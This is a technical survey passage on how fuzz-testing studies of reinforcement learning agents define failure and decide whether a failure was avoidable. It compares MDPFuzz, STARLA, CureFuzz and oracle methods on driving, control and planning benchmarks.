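Driving tests can take their standards from traffic laws, duties of care and right-of-way rules. A walking robot or a video game character has no comparable rules, so a tester has to find a standard elsewhere. Although the reward function already scores every run, MDPFuzz and most of its successors use it only to guide the search and judge failure by a separate criterion.

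Researchers have used three criteria for the verdict:

- **Forbidden state.** The run fails if it ever enters a state on a list, such as two aircraft colliding or a robot lying on the ground. The tester needs the list and a view of the simulator's state, but neither the goal nor the reward. An agent that does nothing useful can pass.
- **Missed goal.** The run fails if the agent has not reached its goal by a deadline. The tester needs to know the goal and choose a reasonable deadline. The check ignores what happened on the way.
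- **Low reward.** The run fails if its total reward is below a threshold. The tester needs the rewards and a threshold. The total doesn't show what the points were for, so good and bad behaviour can cancel out.

An agent violates a safety property when it enters a forbidden state, and a liveness property with a deadline when it fails to reach its goal in time. A low reward may reflect either violation, both or neither.

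All three judge a trained agent. *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead judges the training program, and rejects it if the agent's actions do not match the reward function more closely as training goes on. The paper found that people still made most such judgements by eye. The field is young. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed) found 49 studies on testing such systems from 2013 to May 2025.

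### How an unsafe run can earn more than a safe one

Suppose a learned agent has to drive 500 m through a town. It earns 100 points for arriving, loses one point per second, and loses 10 points for a collision, which does not end the run. The deadline is 60 seconds and the reward threshold is 50 points.

| Run | Reward | Collision check | Deadline check | Reward check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drive, arrives after 45 s | 100 − 45 = 55 | pass | pass | pass |
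| Fast drive, clips a cyclist, arrives after 25 s | 100 − 25 − 10 = 65 | fail | pass | pass |
| Slow drive behind a bus, arrives after 58 s | 100 − 58 = 42 | pass | pass | fail |
| Car never moves off | −60 | pass | fail | fail |

The run that hits a cyclist earns the highest reward, so no minimum-reward threshold can reject it and accept the steady drive. A threshold of 60 would accept the run with the collision and reject the steady drive. The slow drive is safe and on time, but it fails the reward check because a bus reduced its reward.

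If the collision penalty were raised to 100 points, the fast drive that hits the cyclist would score −25 and correctly count as a failure. But the slow drive would still fail, and the parked car would still have the lowest score of the four, so a search for low rewards would lead to parked cars before collisions.

A reward threshold can catch bad behaviour that nobody thought to list, such as a car driving in circles until time runs out. According to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026), *AgentFuzz* (Li, Wan and Özbek, 2022) generates varied starting states, adds up the reward in each run, and labels the run a failure if the total is below a preset threshold. (An unrelated tool, also called AgentFuzz, tests agents built on language models.) Whether these failures are dangerous depends on the reward function and on where the tester sets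 the threshold.

### STARLA's two types of fault

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes functional faults from reward faults. A run has a functional fault if it contains a state that breaks a requirement, whatever reward it earns, and a reward fault if its total reward is below a threshold.

Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, which gains a point for every time step above 60 mph and loses one for every step below. If the total reward must reach 100, a car that drives at 25 mph throughout has a reward fault even if it never hits anything. A car that ignores a stop sign has a functional fault, but may earn a higher reward because it arrives sooner. Even if the reward function penalises unsafe actions, an agent that takes them can still end with an acceptable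 total.

STARLA searches only for functional faults, which its developers consider more critical. It splices together pieces of recorded runs at states where the agent's value estimates are similar. A classifier predicts which spliced runs contain a fault, and STARLA executes the most promising ones at the end to check whether the agent behaves that way.

The tests used two standard control problems. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to climb the hill on the right.

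The study defines functional faults narrowly. In Cart Pole, only a cart that leaves the track counts. A run also ends if the pole falls over, but the study treats this as normal, on the grounds that leaving the track could cause damage and a falling pole would not. In its version of Mountain Car, a run is faulty if the car crosses the left edge of the world, but not if the car never gets out of the valley.

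Given the same number of runs, including the random runs STARLA needs to get started, STARLA found 2,861 faulty runs in Cart Pole and random testing found 2,291. In Mountain Car, STARLA found 657 and random testing found 591. The Cart Pole agent was weak, however. About a third of 6,941 random runs ended with the cart off the track, and the agent kept the pole up for an average of 124 of 200 steps. Finding faults in a policy this weak is not hard, and STARLA's lead over random testing might be quite different on a good one.

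### Safety and performance as separate tests

Functional and reward faults could still go together in practice, in which case the choice between them would hardly matter. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, measured how closely they do, using agents trained to play *Super Mario Bros.*

Tappler and colleagues divide the states in which a game can end into goal states, where the task is done, and unsafe states, such as those where the player loses a life. A search program first plays the level by trial and error. Whenever it reaches an unsafe state, it backs up and tries something else, until it finds a route to the end of the level. The places where it had to back up mark what they call boundary states. At a boundary state the agent can still avoid losing, but at least one action may lead to a state from which every policy loses.

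The safety test replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state, then lets the agent act for 40 steps. The agent fails if it reaches an unsafe state in that time. Because the game and the agent can behave randomly, every test was run 10 times, and the results give how often it failed. Some tests started a little before or after the boundary, and they exposed failures at two places where the basic tests had found none.

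The performance test uses rewards but has no fixed threshold. A fuzzer varies the successful route to produce other routes that earn high rewards and reach new parts of the level. The agent takes over at various points along these routes, and the tester compares the reward it then earns with what the route it took over from earned from the same point. This avoids an arbitrary threshold, since the agent only has to match what a simple search has already achieved. The standard is still relative, so a poor search would set a low one.

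The agents differed in which buttons they could press. After 80,000 rounds of training, the agent with the most options failed about 38% of the basic safety tests, and the one that could only run and jump to the right failed 10%. The test positions were chosen because they were dangerous, so these figures don't measure how often Mario dies in ordinary play.

Across all agents, four stages of training and all the safety tests, the correlation between failure rate and average reward was −0.7. Agents that earned more usually failed less, but reward accounted for only about half of the variation in failure rate. Among the agents with 20,000 rounds of training, the safest earned the least, but among those with 80,000 rounds, the safest earned the most. Tappler and colleagues suspect that even the large penalty for losing a life was too small to make the agent with the most buttons play safely.

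### Why MDPFuzz does not count odd decisions

Pang and colleagues chose forbidden states for MDPFuzz mainly as an alternative to inconsistent answers, not to reward. Most earlier tests of neural networks looked for inconsistent answers. Such a test reports an error if a network steers one way on a clear picture of a road and another way after the tester adds rain to it. This is convenient because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer.

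For an agent that acts many times a second, one odd action may not matter. Pang and colleagues took a driving agent that had won a track of the CARLA simulator's driving competition. Two seconds into a run, they forced its steering from almost straight to a clear right turn, and within a few frames the agent had brought the car back to normal.

They then did this on a larger scale, starting the agent from 1,000 random situations and letting each run last 10 seconds, or 100 decisions. In some randomly chosen frames, they forced the steering fully left or right.

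| Share of decisions altered | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 11.5% |

Almost nine in ten of these runs ended without a collision, even with half of the decisions replaced by the worst possible steering, but a test for inconsistency would have flagged all of the runs.

The experiment is good evidence against treating isolated odd decisions as failures, but weaker evidence about errors that last. One altered decision in 100 is a tenth of a second of bad steering, and when the altered frames are scattered and point in both directions, some of the errors may cancel out. A real fault is likely to persist, because the network receives nearly the same image a tenth of a second later and may well make the same mistake. Steering fully left for five consecutive seconds would probably give a much higher figure than 11.5%.

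One of the failures MDPFuzz found is of this persistent sort. The car starts from rest with a fence ahead, accelerates without adjusting its steering, and hits the fence after five seconds. A tester would see no sudden change in the agent's decisions during the run.

### What MDPFuzz counts as a failure

Pang and colleagues tested five agents in four environments and defined failure separately for each environment. They fuzzed each agent in three 12-hour runs. The counts below are averages.

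| Agent | A run fails if | Steps per run | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driver trained by reinforcement learning | the car hits another vehicle or a building | 100 | 3,477 | 162 (4.7%) |
| CARLA driver trained to imitate an expert | the car hits another vehicle or a building | 200 | 3,167 | 88 (2.8%) |
| ACAS Xu, which steers an aircraft away from others | the aircraft collides with another | 100 | 161,543 | 136 (0.08%) |
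| Cooperative navigation, in which three agents must reach a set of landmarks | two of the agents collide | 100 | 531,200 | 81 (0.02%) |
| BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot on rough ground | the robot falls and its head touches the ground | 300 | 6,602 | 124 (1.9%) |

The number of tests varies widely because cooperative navigation and ACAS Xu involve little physics and run quickly, while CARLA has to render a city. The percentages aren't a safety ranking of the agents, because the fuzzer was designed to find failures and ran far more tests in some environments than in others. In two hours of random sampling before the fuzzing began, the first CARLA driver failed once. At that rate, it would have failed about six times in 12 hours, compared with the 162 failures found by fuzzing, though one failure is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

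The fuzzer alters different parts of the starting state in each environment. In CARLA, it shifts the positions and angles of 100 vehicles. For ACAS Xu, it changes the positions and speeds of the aircraft, with speeds capped at 1,100 feet per second. For the walking robot, it changes the order of steps, stumps and flat stretches. Pang and colleagues count a failure only if an ideal policy could have avoided it.

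These definitions are clear and hard to argue with, but an agent can avoid failure under them without doing its job. Pang and colleagues point out that the car in CARLA starts from rest and can always avoid a crash by stopping. A car that never moved would therefore never fail, and neither would three navigation agents that stayed still and ignored their landmarks.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) has the same gap. It tests a simulated humanoid whose task is to walk forward as fast as possible, but a run passes if the humanoid stays upright for 1,000 steps. The humanoid starts on its feet, so it could pass by balancing in place.

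A list of forbidden states can also leave out real failures. The definition for CARLA mentions vehicles and buildings, but the failure described above involved a fence. Presumably the check Pang and colleagues ran covers more than their written definition. A run that stops after 10 seconds also misses any collision that would have happened later.

### Reward as a guide

MDPFuzz uses rewards only to decide what to try next. It keeps an altered starting state if the agent then earns less. Pang and colleagues let users substitute their own definition of failure, provided the failures tend to bring low rewards. The fast drive in the invented table breaks this condition. MDPFuzz would report the collision if it came across it, but the reward would not guide its search there.

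Rewards also determine which starting states it picks. It nudges a state by a small amount ΔS, runs the agent again, and computes

sensitivity = |r − r_Δ| / ‖ΔS‖,

where r and r_Δ are the rewards before and after the nudge and ‖ΔS‖ is the size of the nudge. If a nudge of 0.1 changes the reward from 50 to 30, the sensitivity is 200. If it changes the reward from 50 to 49, the sensitivity is 10. The fuzzer picks the first state 20 times as often as the second, because small changes there seem to make a large difference to how the agent behaves.

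The other reason to keep a starting state is novelty. Comparing a new run with every stored run would take 54 seconds once there were 1,000 of them. MDPFuzz instead maintains a statistical model of the runs it has seen and asks how probable the new one is. The Markov property makes this manageable. Since each state depends only on the one before, the probability density of a whole run is

p = Pr(s₀) × ∏ Pr(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / Pr(sₜ),

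and the model needs to cover only single states and pairs of neighbouring states. This takes a quarter of a second however many runs came before. In an example with a threshold of 0.01, a run with a density of 0.008 counts as new. The model then absorbs it, which raises the density of such runs to 0.048, so the next similar run no longer counts.

Pang and colleagues found more failures with the novelty model than without it. On ACAS Xu, the two versions found similar numbers of failures for the first four hours. After that, the version with the model found 37 more, while the version without it found almost none and ran out of starting states. The replication study mentioned earlier mostly found fewer failures with the model than without it.

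How well the reward guides a fuzzer depends on whether it distinguishes between passing runs. Lin and colleagues studied this with agents that fail less than 1% of the time. In Cart Pole, the agent earns one point per step and passes after 500 steps, so every passing run earns exactly 500. A fuzzer that looks for falling rewards therefore gets no useful signal until the agent has failed. In Mountain Car, the agent loses a point per step, so a run that reaches the flag after 190 steps scores lower than one that takes 120, and is closer to failing at the 200-step limit.

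They counted how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 attempts:

| Environment | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Lin and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

MDPFuzz also received 2,000 passing runs beforehand, which these figures exclude. It did far better than random testing in Mountain Car and far worse in Cart Pole, as expected from their reward functions. But reward functions don't explain every result, since MDPFuzz did slightly worse than random testing in Lunar Lander, even though the reward there varies with speed, angle and distance from the landing pad.

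Lin and colleagues' own method does not use rewards. The tester specifies which starting conditions they expect to be hardest, such as a cart that is already moving fast, and the method tries those before exploring others. This works well if the tester understands the task. Anyone who knows Mountain Car can see that the hardest start is at a standstill in the middle of the valley, but in a city with 100 vehicles it is unclear which arrangement is hardest.

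Average reward can also fail to reflect an improvement in safety. Pang and colleagues took failing runs of the ACAS Xu networks, labelled by hand the actions that would have avoided the collisions, and retrained the networks on them. A new 12-hour campaign found 29 failures, compared with 139 before. On 3,000 ordinary starting states, the average reward went from 30.73 to 30.74. None of those 3,000 runs had led to a collision before retraining, so the average was never going to change much. Anyone who evaluates a well-trained agent by its average reward in ordinary conditions faces the same problem, because failures this rare barely affect the average.

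### CureFuzz keeps the definition and changes the search

In *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) distinguish reward from failure more explicitly than Pang and colleagues do. Their fuzzer, CureFuzz, reports a run whose reward falls below a threshold only if something catastrophic also happens. They use the same agents and crash definitions as MDPFuzz.

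CureFuzz replaces MDPFuzz's measure of novelty with two small neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict the first one's output for every state the fuzzer encounters. The prediction is good in familiar states, so a large error means that the fuzzer has rarely seen anything similar, and it explores further from there. On the first CARLA driver, measuring novelty this way takes 0.008 seconds, compared with 0.855 for MDPFuzz's model on the same machine.

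A starting state gets more attention if its reward is low, if the prediction error is high, or if a small nudge makes the run end somewhere quite different. In 12 hours CureFuzz found more failures than MDPFuzz for all five agents:

| Agent | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 295 |
| CARLA, imitation | 86 | 181 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 268 |
| Cooperative navigation | 52 | 85 |
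| BipedalWalker | 126 | 658 |

Because CureFuzz and MDPFuzz used the same checks, the difference in their results reflects how they search. That difference may not hold across studies. In this comparison, MDPFuzz found 120 failures in the CARLA agent, while Pang and colleagues had reported 162 for the same agent. Kang and colleagues later found that an updated version of MDPFuzz outperformed CureFuzz.

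### The same environment with different failures

Few studies share definitions of failure as He and colleagues and Pang and colleagues do. More often, studies use an environment of the same name but define failure differently.

| Environment | Study | A run fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Zolfagharian and colleagues | the cart leaves the track |
| Cart Pole | Lin and colleagues | the cart leaves the track or the pole tilts more than 12° |
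| Mountain Car | Zolfagharian and colleagues | the car crosses the left edge |
| Mountain Car | Lin and colleagues; Kang and colleagues | the car does not reach the flag within 200 steps |
| CARLA | Pang and colleagues; He and colleagues | the car collides |
| CARLA | Kang and colleagues | the car collides or does not arrive within 200 steps |

A Mountain Car agent that sits in the valley for 200 steps passes under STARLA's definition and fails under the other definition. Zolfagharian and colleagues do not count a functional fault when a Cart Pole agent drops the pole at once without leaving the track, even though the agent was trained only to balance the pole. Failure counts from these studies are therefore not comparable, even for similar agents.

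In the versions of Cart Pole and Mountain Car that Lin and colleagues use, a tester could apply a reward threshold and find the same failures. A Cart Pole run fails exactly when its reward is below 500, and a Mountain Car run fails exactly when it takes more than 200 steps, which puts its reward below −200. These two problems are popular because they run fast, but they don't help determine whether a reward threshold would be an adequate check for a car, which can offset the penalty for a collision with rewards for speed.

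In CARLA, Kang and colleagues now count a car that waits too long behind a stopped lorry as a failure, along with one that drives into it. This change is easy to overlook because they still call every failure a crash and write that they follow the experimental settings of earlier work, including MDPFuzz. Their runs can also last twice as long as MDPFuzz's 100 steps for its reinforcement-learning driver, which leaves more time for a collision.

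The driving agent failed 7.2% of 1,000 random tests. Failures included late arrivals as well as collisions, so 7.2% is an upper limit on how often the agent hit something. For BipedalWalker, the study kept the older definition and counted only falls within 300 steps.

Late arrivals are worth counting as failures because, if only collisions count, a car that starts from rest can pass by staying where it is, provided that nobody drives into it. DriveFuzz checks for stalled cars for much the same reason. But a deadline also makes it harder to show that a test was fair, because staying still is no longer a way to pass. If the car has to arrive within 200 steps, the tester needs some way of knowing that a better driver would have got through the traffic in time.

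## Telling a bad policy from an impossible situation

A tester can blame a car's policy for a crash or a late arrival only if another policy could have avoided that failure from the same starting state.

### The formal definition

Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy* (2022), turn this idea into a definition. They work in AI planning, which studies how programs find sequences of actions that reach a goal. A state s is a bug in policy π if

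|V(π, s) − V_opt(s)| > 0.

V(π, s) is the value that policy π achieves starting from situation s, and V_opt(s) is the best value that any policy can achieve from s. The gap is the difference between them. A bug in this sense is a situation that the policy handles worse than necessary, so one defect in the policy can create thousands of bugs.

The tester decides what V measures, and it need not be the training reward. To test for safety, V can be 1 if the run avoids failure and 0 otherwise. A state is then a bug if the policy fails from it but some other policy would not. V can also measure how efficiently the policy reaches the goal, in which case a successful run exposes a bug if another policy could have reached the goal more efficiently.

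The braking car from the earlier examples brakes at 4 m/s², although it could brake at 6 m/s². At 6 m/s², it would stop from 15 m/s in 7.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 26.3 m, where the 7.5 m is the distance it travels during its half-second delay.

| Obstacle at | Impact speed under the policy | Impact speed with hardest braking | Bug, if V records only collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 11.2 m/s | 8.7 m/s | no |
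| 30 m | 6.7 m/s | no impact | yes |
| 37 m | no impact | no impact | no |
| 40 m | no impact | no impact | no |

Harder braking would prevent the collision at 30 m but not the one at 20 m, so only the collision at 30 m is a bug in the policy. If V measured impact speed instead, both would be bugs, because harder braking would also reduce the impact speed at 20 m.

Whether the collision at 20 m is a bug depends on which policies count as alternatives. If the car's hardware causes the half-second delay, every policy is subject to it. If the policy causes the delay, a quicker policy could stop in 18.75 m, so the collision is a bug. Letting the car steer around the obstacle might also change the answer. Blame under traffic rules is a separate question, because those rules may hold another driver responsible for a collision that the car could have avoided.

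A test that ignores whether failures were avoidable can be almost meaningless. In Spanner, a planning problem with dead ends, Steinmetz and colleagues' fuzzer took random actions to produce about 143 test states per problem, and the policy failed from about 140 of them. A checker written specially for Spanner showed that none of these was solvable. The random actions had led to dead ends before the policy took over, even though the fuzzer skipped actions that a quick test showed to be hopeless. In two other problems with dead ends, MatchingBlocksworld and Floortile, only 1.1% and 4.6% of the failures were avoidable. All failures were avoidable in six problems where the agent can undo the effects of any action.

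### Why an exact check is out of reach

A tester can confirm a bug by finding one policy that does better, but ruling a bug out requires showing that no policy does better, which can mean considering every possible course of action. An agent with five actions has almost ten million possible sequences of ten actions, and nearly 10⁷⁰ sequences of a hundred. Good algorithms skip most of these, but deciding whether a state is a bug is still at least as hard as optimal planning. People often train a policy because planning is too slow, so an exact check tends to be impossible where testing is most useful. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore look for oracles that confirm some bugs and leave other states undecided.

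Testers can try to estimate V_opt(s) using bounds from planning research. Optimistic bounds are at least as good as the true optimum, and pessimistic bounds are no better than it. Suppose a lorry's policy delivers a parcel at a cost of 12. An optimistic bound of 7 shows that no plan costs less than 7, but the best plan might still cost 12, so the bound doesn't show that the policy is suboptimal. A pessimistic bound of 10 proves a bug, because the policy's cost is at least 2 above the optimum. However, it also implies that a plan costing at most 10 exists, so the tester has in effect had to find a better solution than the policy's.

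Comparing two states does not get around this. Suppose the policy's cost was 5 before the fuzzer altered the state and 12 afterwards. If the optimal cost rose by less than 7, the policy must have got worse relative to the optimum. Proving this with bounds requires the pessimistic bound on the optimal cost after the change to exceed the optimistic bound before it by less than 7. The optimistic bound before the change is at most 5, because the policy achieved 5, so the pessimistic bound after the change must be below 12, which proves the bug without the comparison. Steinmetz and colleagues prove this in general.

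Bounds that assume best-case conditions can still show that a policy was not at fault. A car that brakes at no more than 6 m/s² needs at least 18.75 m to stop from 15 m/s, even if it starts braking immediately. If an obstacle appears 15 m ahead at that speed, no braking policy can avoid it.

Steinmetz and colleagues tried several ways of finding better solutions on ten problems from planning competitions, with neural networks as the policies. One oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions and then lets the policy continue. If the policy now reaches the goal, the original state was solvable. Every failure in the Transport and VisitAll problems was avoidable, but this lookahead confirmed that for 98% of the failures in Transport and only 20% in VisitAll. It misses cases where the policy needs more than two better decisions before it can succeed. Another oracle uses a program called Aras,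 which takes a plan that reaches the goal and looks for a more efficient version. It can show that a successful plan was wasteful, but it cannot help when the policy fails to reach the goal.

### Failing an easier test

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) uses the tested policy's success in a harder situation as evidence that the policy should have coped with an easier one. This avoids the search for a better policy.

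A state t relaxes a state s if t is at least as easy as s. More exactly, for any policy starting from s, some policy starting from t avoids failure whenever the first one does, given the same random events. If the tested policy succeeds from s but fails from t, then t is a bug. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks whether the results of related tests have the expected relationship when nobody knows the right result for either test.

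The same reasoning works with probabilities. Suppose a policy crashes in 10% of runs on a busy road and in 30% of runs on the same road with one car removed. The best policy for the emptier road crashes in at most 10% of runs, because a driver could make the same decisions as on the busy road. The tested policy's 30% crash rate is therefore higher than necessary.

Eniser and colleagues tested agents in three simulated environments. In Highway, which has two lanes of traffic, they made situations easier by removing a car ahead of the agent. In Lunar Lander they lowered the ground, and in BipedalWalker they smoothed it. For each test state, the oracle tried up to 500 variants, each with one small change. Large changes are less useful because a policy that fails a test is unlikely to pass a much harder one.

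Highway is small enough to check exactly, and relaxations confirmed 553 of 589 bugs (94%) on average. A simpler oracle checks that the agent's next action stays the same when the situation gets easier. With one fixed sequence of random events per state, it confirmed 40 of 80 bugs, while relaxations confirmed 71.

In Lunar Lander, a separate search showed that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable. This happens because random actions easily put the lander in a position it can't recover from, according to *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025), a thesis that includes a fuller version of this work.

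Checking a state with fixed random events is much faster than comparing crash probabilities. In Enişer's Highway experiments, it took 0.4 seconds per state instead of 10.1. But the faster check can count a sensible risk as a bug if it happened to end badly. This seems to be rare in Lunar Lander, where 98% of the bugs found with fixed events were still bugs when Enişer and colleagues compared probabilities.

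The proof for the probability version assumes exact probabilities, but Eniser and colleagues estimate each one from 50 runs and may compare a state with 500 variants. With that many noisy comparisons, a variant could look safer by chance. They leave proper confidence bounds to future work.

A change that looks like a relaxation may make the agent's task harder. Removing a car can't do this in Highway, where the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes. In more realistic traffic, a driver who had been stuck behind the removed car might speed up and close a gap that the agent needed.

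Relaxations can't expose a policy that is consistently bad. Moving the obstacle further away makes the braking car's task easier, but the car never hits a distant obstacle if it stops in time for a nearer one, so changing the distance would never reveal the bug at 30 m.

### Computing which situation is easier

Eniser and colleagues chose their relaxations by hand. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), have a program derive them from a formal description of every action. The program computes a function D(s, t), which is a guaranteed minimum for how much cheaper the best plan from t is than the best plan from s. If the policy's own costs from the two states are c(s) and c(t), then t is a bug whenever

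c(s) − c(t) < D(s, t).

Suppose D(s, t) = 3 and the policy needs 10 to reach the goal from s and 9 from t. The best plan from t needs at most 10 − 3 = 7, so the policy's 9 reveals a bug. A simple relaxation would have missed this bug because the policy did better from t, the easier state.

D can also be negative. If D(s, t) = −2, t may be harder than s, but by no more than 2. A policy that needs 10 from s and 13 from t has a bug at t, because there must be a plan from t that needs at most 12.

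Eisenhut and colleagues tried two ways of using this function on nine planning problems. One method creates up to ten variants of each test state and runs the policy on them. The other records the lowest known cost for every state seen so far and uses D to pass each improvement to related states, so one good plan can expose bugs in states the tester had already examined.

The results varied greatly between problems. In Satellite, the record-keeping method flagged 52.7% of all test states as bugs without any search. A combination of Aras and a search for new plans flagged 54.5%, and adding record-keeping raised that to 58.1%. In Storage, record-keeping alone flagged only 3.8%, search flagged 32.6%, and the two together did no better than search alone. Record-keeping tended to find its bugs sooner, though.

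The method needs a complete formal model of what each action does. Planning problems come with such a model, but a driving simulator such as CARLA does not.

### Comparing a policy with its earlier versions

Training produces many intermediate versions of a policy, which developers usually throw away. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares the tested policy with these versions. If any other policy does better from a state, that state counts as a bug in the tested policy.

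Suppose an earlier version of the braking car's policy braked at 5.5 m/s². It would stop in 28 m, which would prove that the collision at 30 m was avoidable, even if that version was worse in every other respect.

The competitor doesn't have to complete the task. If it does better from a point partway through the tested policy's run, the tester can combine the tested policy's run up to that point with the competitor's run from there. If the competitor finds a better route between two points on the tested policy's run but then fails to finish, that section still counts.

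Running many policies takes time, so Sievers and colleagues chose 20 of 240 versions and ran no more than five from any one state. They tracked how many bugs each version had exposed per run and tried the most successful versions first. They tested the method on ten planning problems. For four of these, the table gives the share of the tested policy's failures that each method proved avoidable.

| Problem | Search | Eisenhut and colleagues' method with search | Policy comparison | All combined |
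|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 64.9% | 98.6% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Blocksworld | 27.3% | 48.1% | 35.4% | 75.0% |
| Floortile | 0.0% | 2.6% | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| Sokoban | 60.1% | 73.2% | 6.1% | 73.2% |

Policy comparison works badly if all the versions share a weakness, which may have happened in Sokoban. The low figures for Floortile are harder to interpret because it has dead ends, so many of the failures may have been unavoidable. In Blocksworld every move can be undone, so all the failures were avoidable, and even the combined method missed a quarter of them.

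A tester can also create a competitor by modifying the tested policy. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extract rules from a policy's behaviour, such as Pac-Man going north towards food. They extend each rule to similar situations, such as food in another direction, and force the agent to follow it. If the agent then earns more reward, it had not learned the general rule. They found weaknesses this way in eleven environments based on *Pac-Man* and highway driving. But a higher average reward does not show that any particular failure was avoidable.

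### Which decision made failure unavoidable

When a run ends in an avoidable failure, the starting state counts as a bug, even though the policy's first decision may have been good. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) look for the decision that caused the failure. They also allow for actions with uncertain outcomes, such as telling a truck to slow down, which may have no effect.

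In their terms, a policy is safe from a state if no possible sequence of outcomes leads to failure. A state is safe if at least one policy is safe from it. A fault is a decision made in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe state, from which no policy is guaranteed to avoid failure.

Suppose the policy for the braking car with an obstacle at 30 m chooses how hard to brake every tenth of a second. After 0.8 s of gentle braking, the car is travelling at 11.8 m/s with 11.8 m to go, and hard braking would still stop it in 11.6 m. A tenth of a second later, it has 10.6 m left but needs 10.8 m to stop. The fault is therefore the ninth decision to brake gently.

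A developer could easily misread this result, because only the ninth decision counts as the fault even though the first eight were just as gentle and used up most of the margin. Correcting the ninth decision alone would not prevent the collision.

Jain and colleagues also measure how many decisions an alternative policy has to change in a run. If one change is enough, the bug may be easy to fix. The braking car would have to brake hard in at least ten decisions, so a check allowing only one change would miss the bug. In their experiments, checks that allowed only one or two changes confirmed far fewer bugs and were no faster at confirming them.

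Tracing failure to single decisions works for safety but not always for reaching a goal. A policy that never leaves the safe states can't violate safety, so every avoidable violation must contain a fault. But an agent can fail to reach a goal without any single decision being to blame. For example, there might be two rooms, each with one door to the goal and one to the other room. An agent that always goes to the other room never reaches the goal, even though it could still choose the right door after each decision. Steinmetz and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they define bugs by the whole run.

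Jain and colleagues tested small neural networks on planning puzzles, trucks moving along a line, and control problems such as Cart Pole. They worked backwards along each failing run and found at least one fault in 86% of the runs, and almost all of these had exactly one. If each action has only one possible outcome, a run can't contain more than one fault, because no action leads from an unsafe state back to a safe one. If outcomes are uncertain, the agent can return to a safe state by luck and then commit another fault.

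Their definition considers only the worst case, so it can classify a policy's avoidable mistakes as unavoidable. If a car's brakes might fail every time the driver uses them, no policy can guarantee that a moving car will stop. Every moving state is then unsafe, and the policy's only mistake under this definition is setting off. Eniser and colleagues' comparison of crash probabilities handles this case better, since a policy that brakes early would still crash less often than one that brakes late.

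### How fuzzers argue that a test was fair

Fuzzers for complex simulators usually have no formal model and no time for a thorough search, so their designers rely on simpler arguments. In MDPFuzz, Pang and colleagues argue that a safe action always exists because the car in CARLA can stop. They therefore treat any collision as the policy's fault, even one that had become inevitable, because the car could have avoided getting into that position.

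Under this argument, every avoidable failure counts against the policy, but an unavoidable one can too, because a car that stays still can be hit by another vehicle. The argument is also weaker outside CARLA. Three navigation agents can stay where they are, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so whether it can avoid another aircraft depends on their positions and speeds. Pang and colleagues have better evidence that the failing ACAS Xu runs they used for retraining were avoidable, because they hand-labelled the actions that would have prevented those collisions.

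Kang and colleagues set a deadline in CARLA that an agent cannot meet by stopping. In all three of their environments, they count a tested agent's failure only if a second, independently trained agent, the validation policy, succeeds in the same situation. The validation policy for each environment was the available policy that failed least often in random tests.

| Environment | Tested agent's failure rate in random tests | Validation policy's failure rate |
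|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 1.1% | 0% |
| BipedalWalker | 1.6% | 0% |
| CARLA | 7.2% | 2.5% |

If a simulation repeats exactly, the validation policy's success proves that the situation was solvable. If chance events differ between the two runs, the validation policy may have had an easier run, and researchers could wrongly blame the tested agent.

The check is more likely to err by discarding avoidable failures. Kang and colleagues discard a run when both policies fail, even though the two may share a weakness. In CARLA, the validation policy fails 2.5% of random tests and the tested agent fails 7.2%. The check could therefore discard from none to about a third of the agent's failures in those tests, depending on how many tests both policies fail.

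The actual share may have been small in random testing. Kang and colleagues ran 2,377 random tests in an average 12-hour campaign and counted 157 failures after the check, or 6.6%. This is close to the agent's 7.2% failure rate without the check, and samples of this size are too small to measure the difference reliably.

The check may discard more failures from a fuzzer that steers towards difficult situations. MDPFuzz found 291 failures in CARLA that passed the check, compared with 157 for random testing. If the validation policy also struggled in the situations MDPFuzz chose, the true difference was larger. Kang and colleagues do not discuss this possible error among the threats to their study's validity.

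They also rule out some situations before testing. In Mountain Car, they fix the starting velocity to avoid tests they consider invalid, such as a standing start at the bottom of the valley. But Lin and colleagues treated that start as the hardest case rather than an impossible one, so excluding it may remove the kind of test that a good agent is most likely to fail.

Other evidence could settle some of the runs in which both policies fail. The *Super Mario* tests described earlier start from points on a recorded route that reaches the end of the level, which shows that those points are solvable even if the tester has no strong policy. A tester could also try several validation policies, or let one take over partway through the run, as Sievers and colleagues do. If none of them succeeds, the run remains undecided unless an optimistic bound or an exhaustive search shows that the situation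 was impossible.

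## Confirming and counting violations

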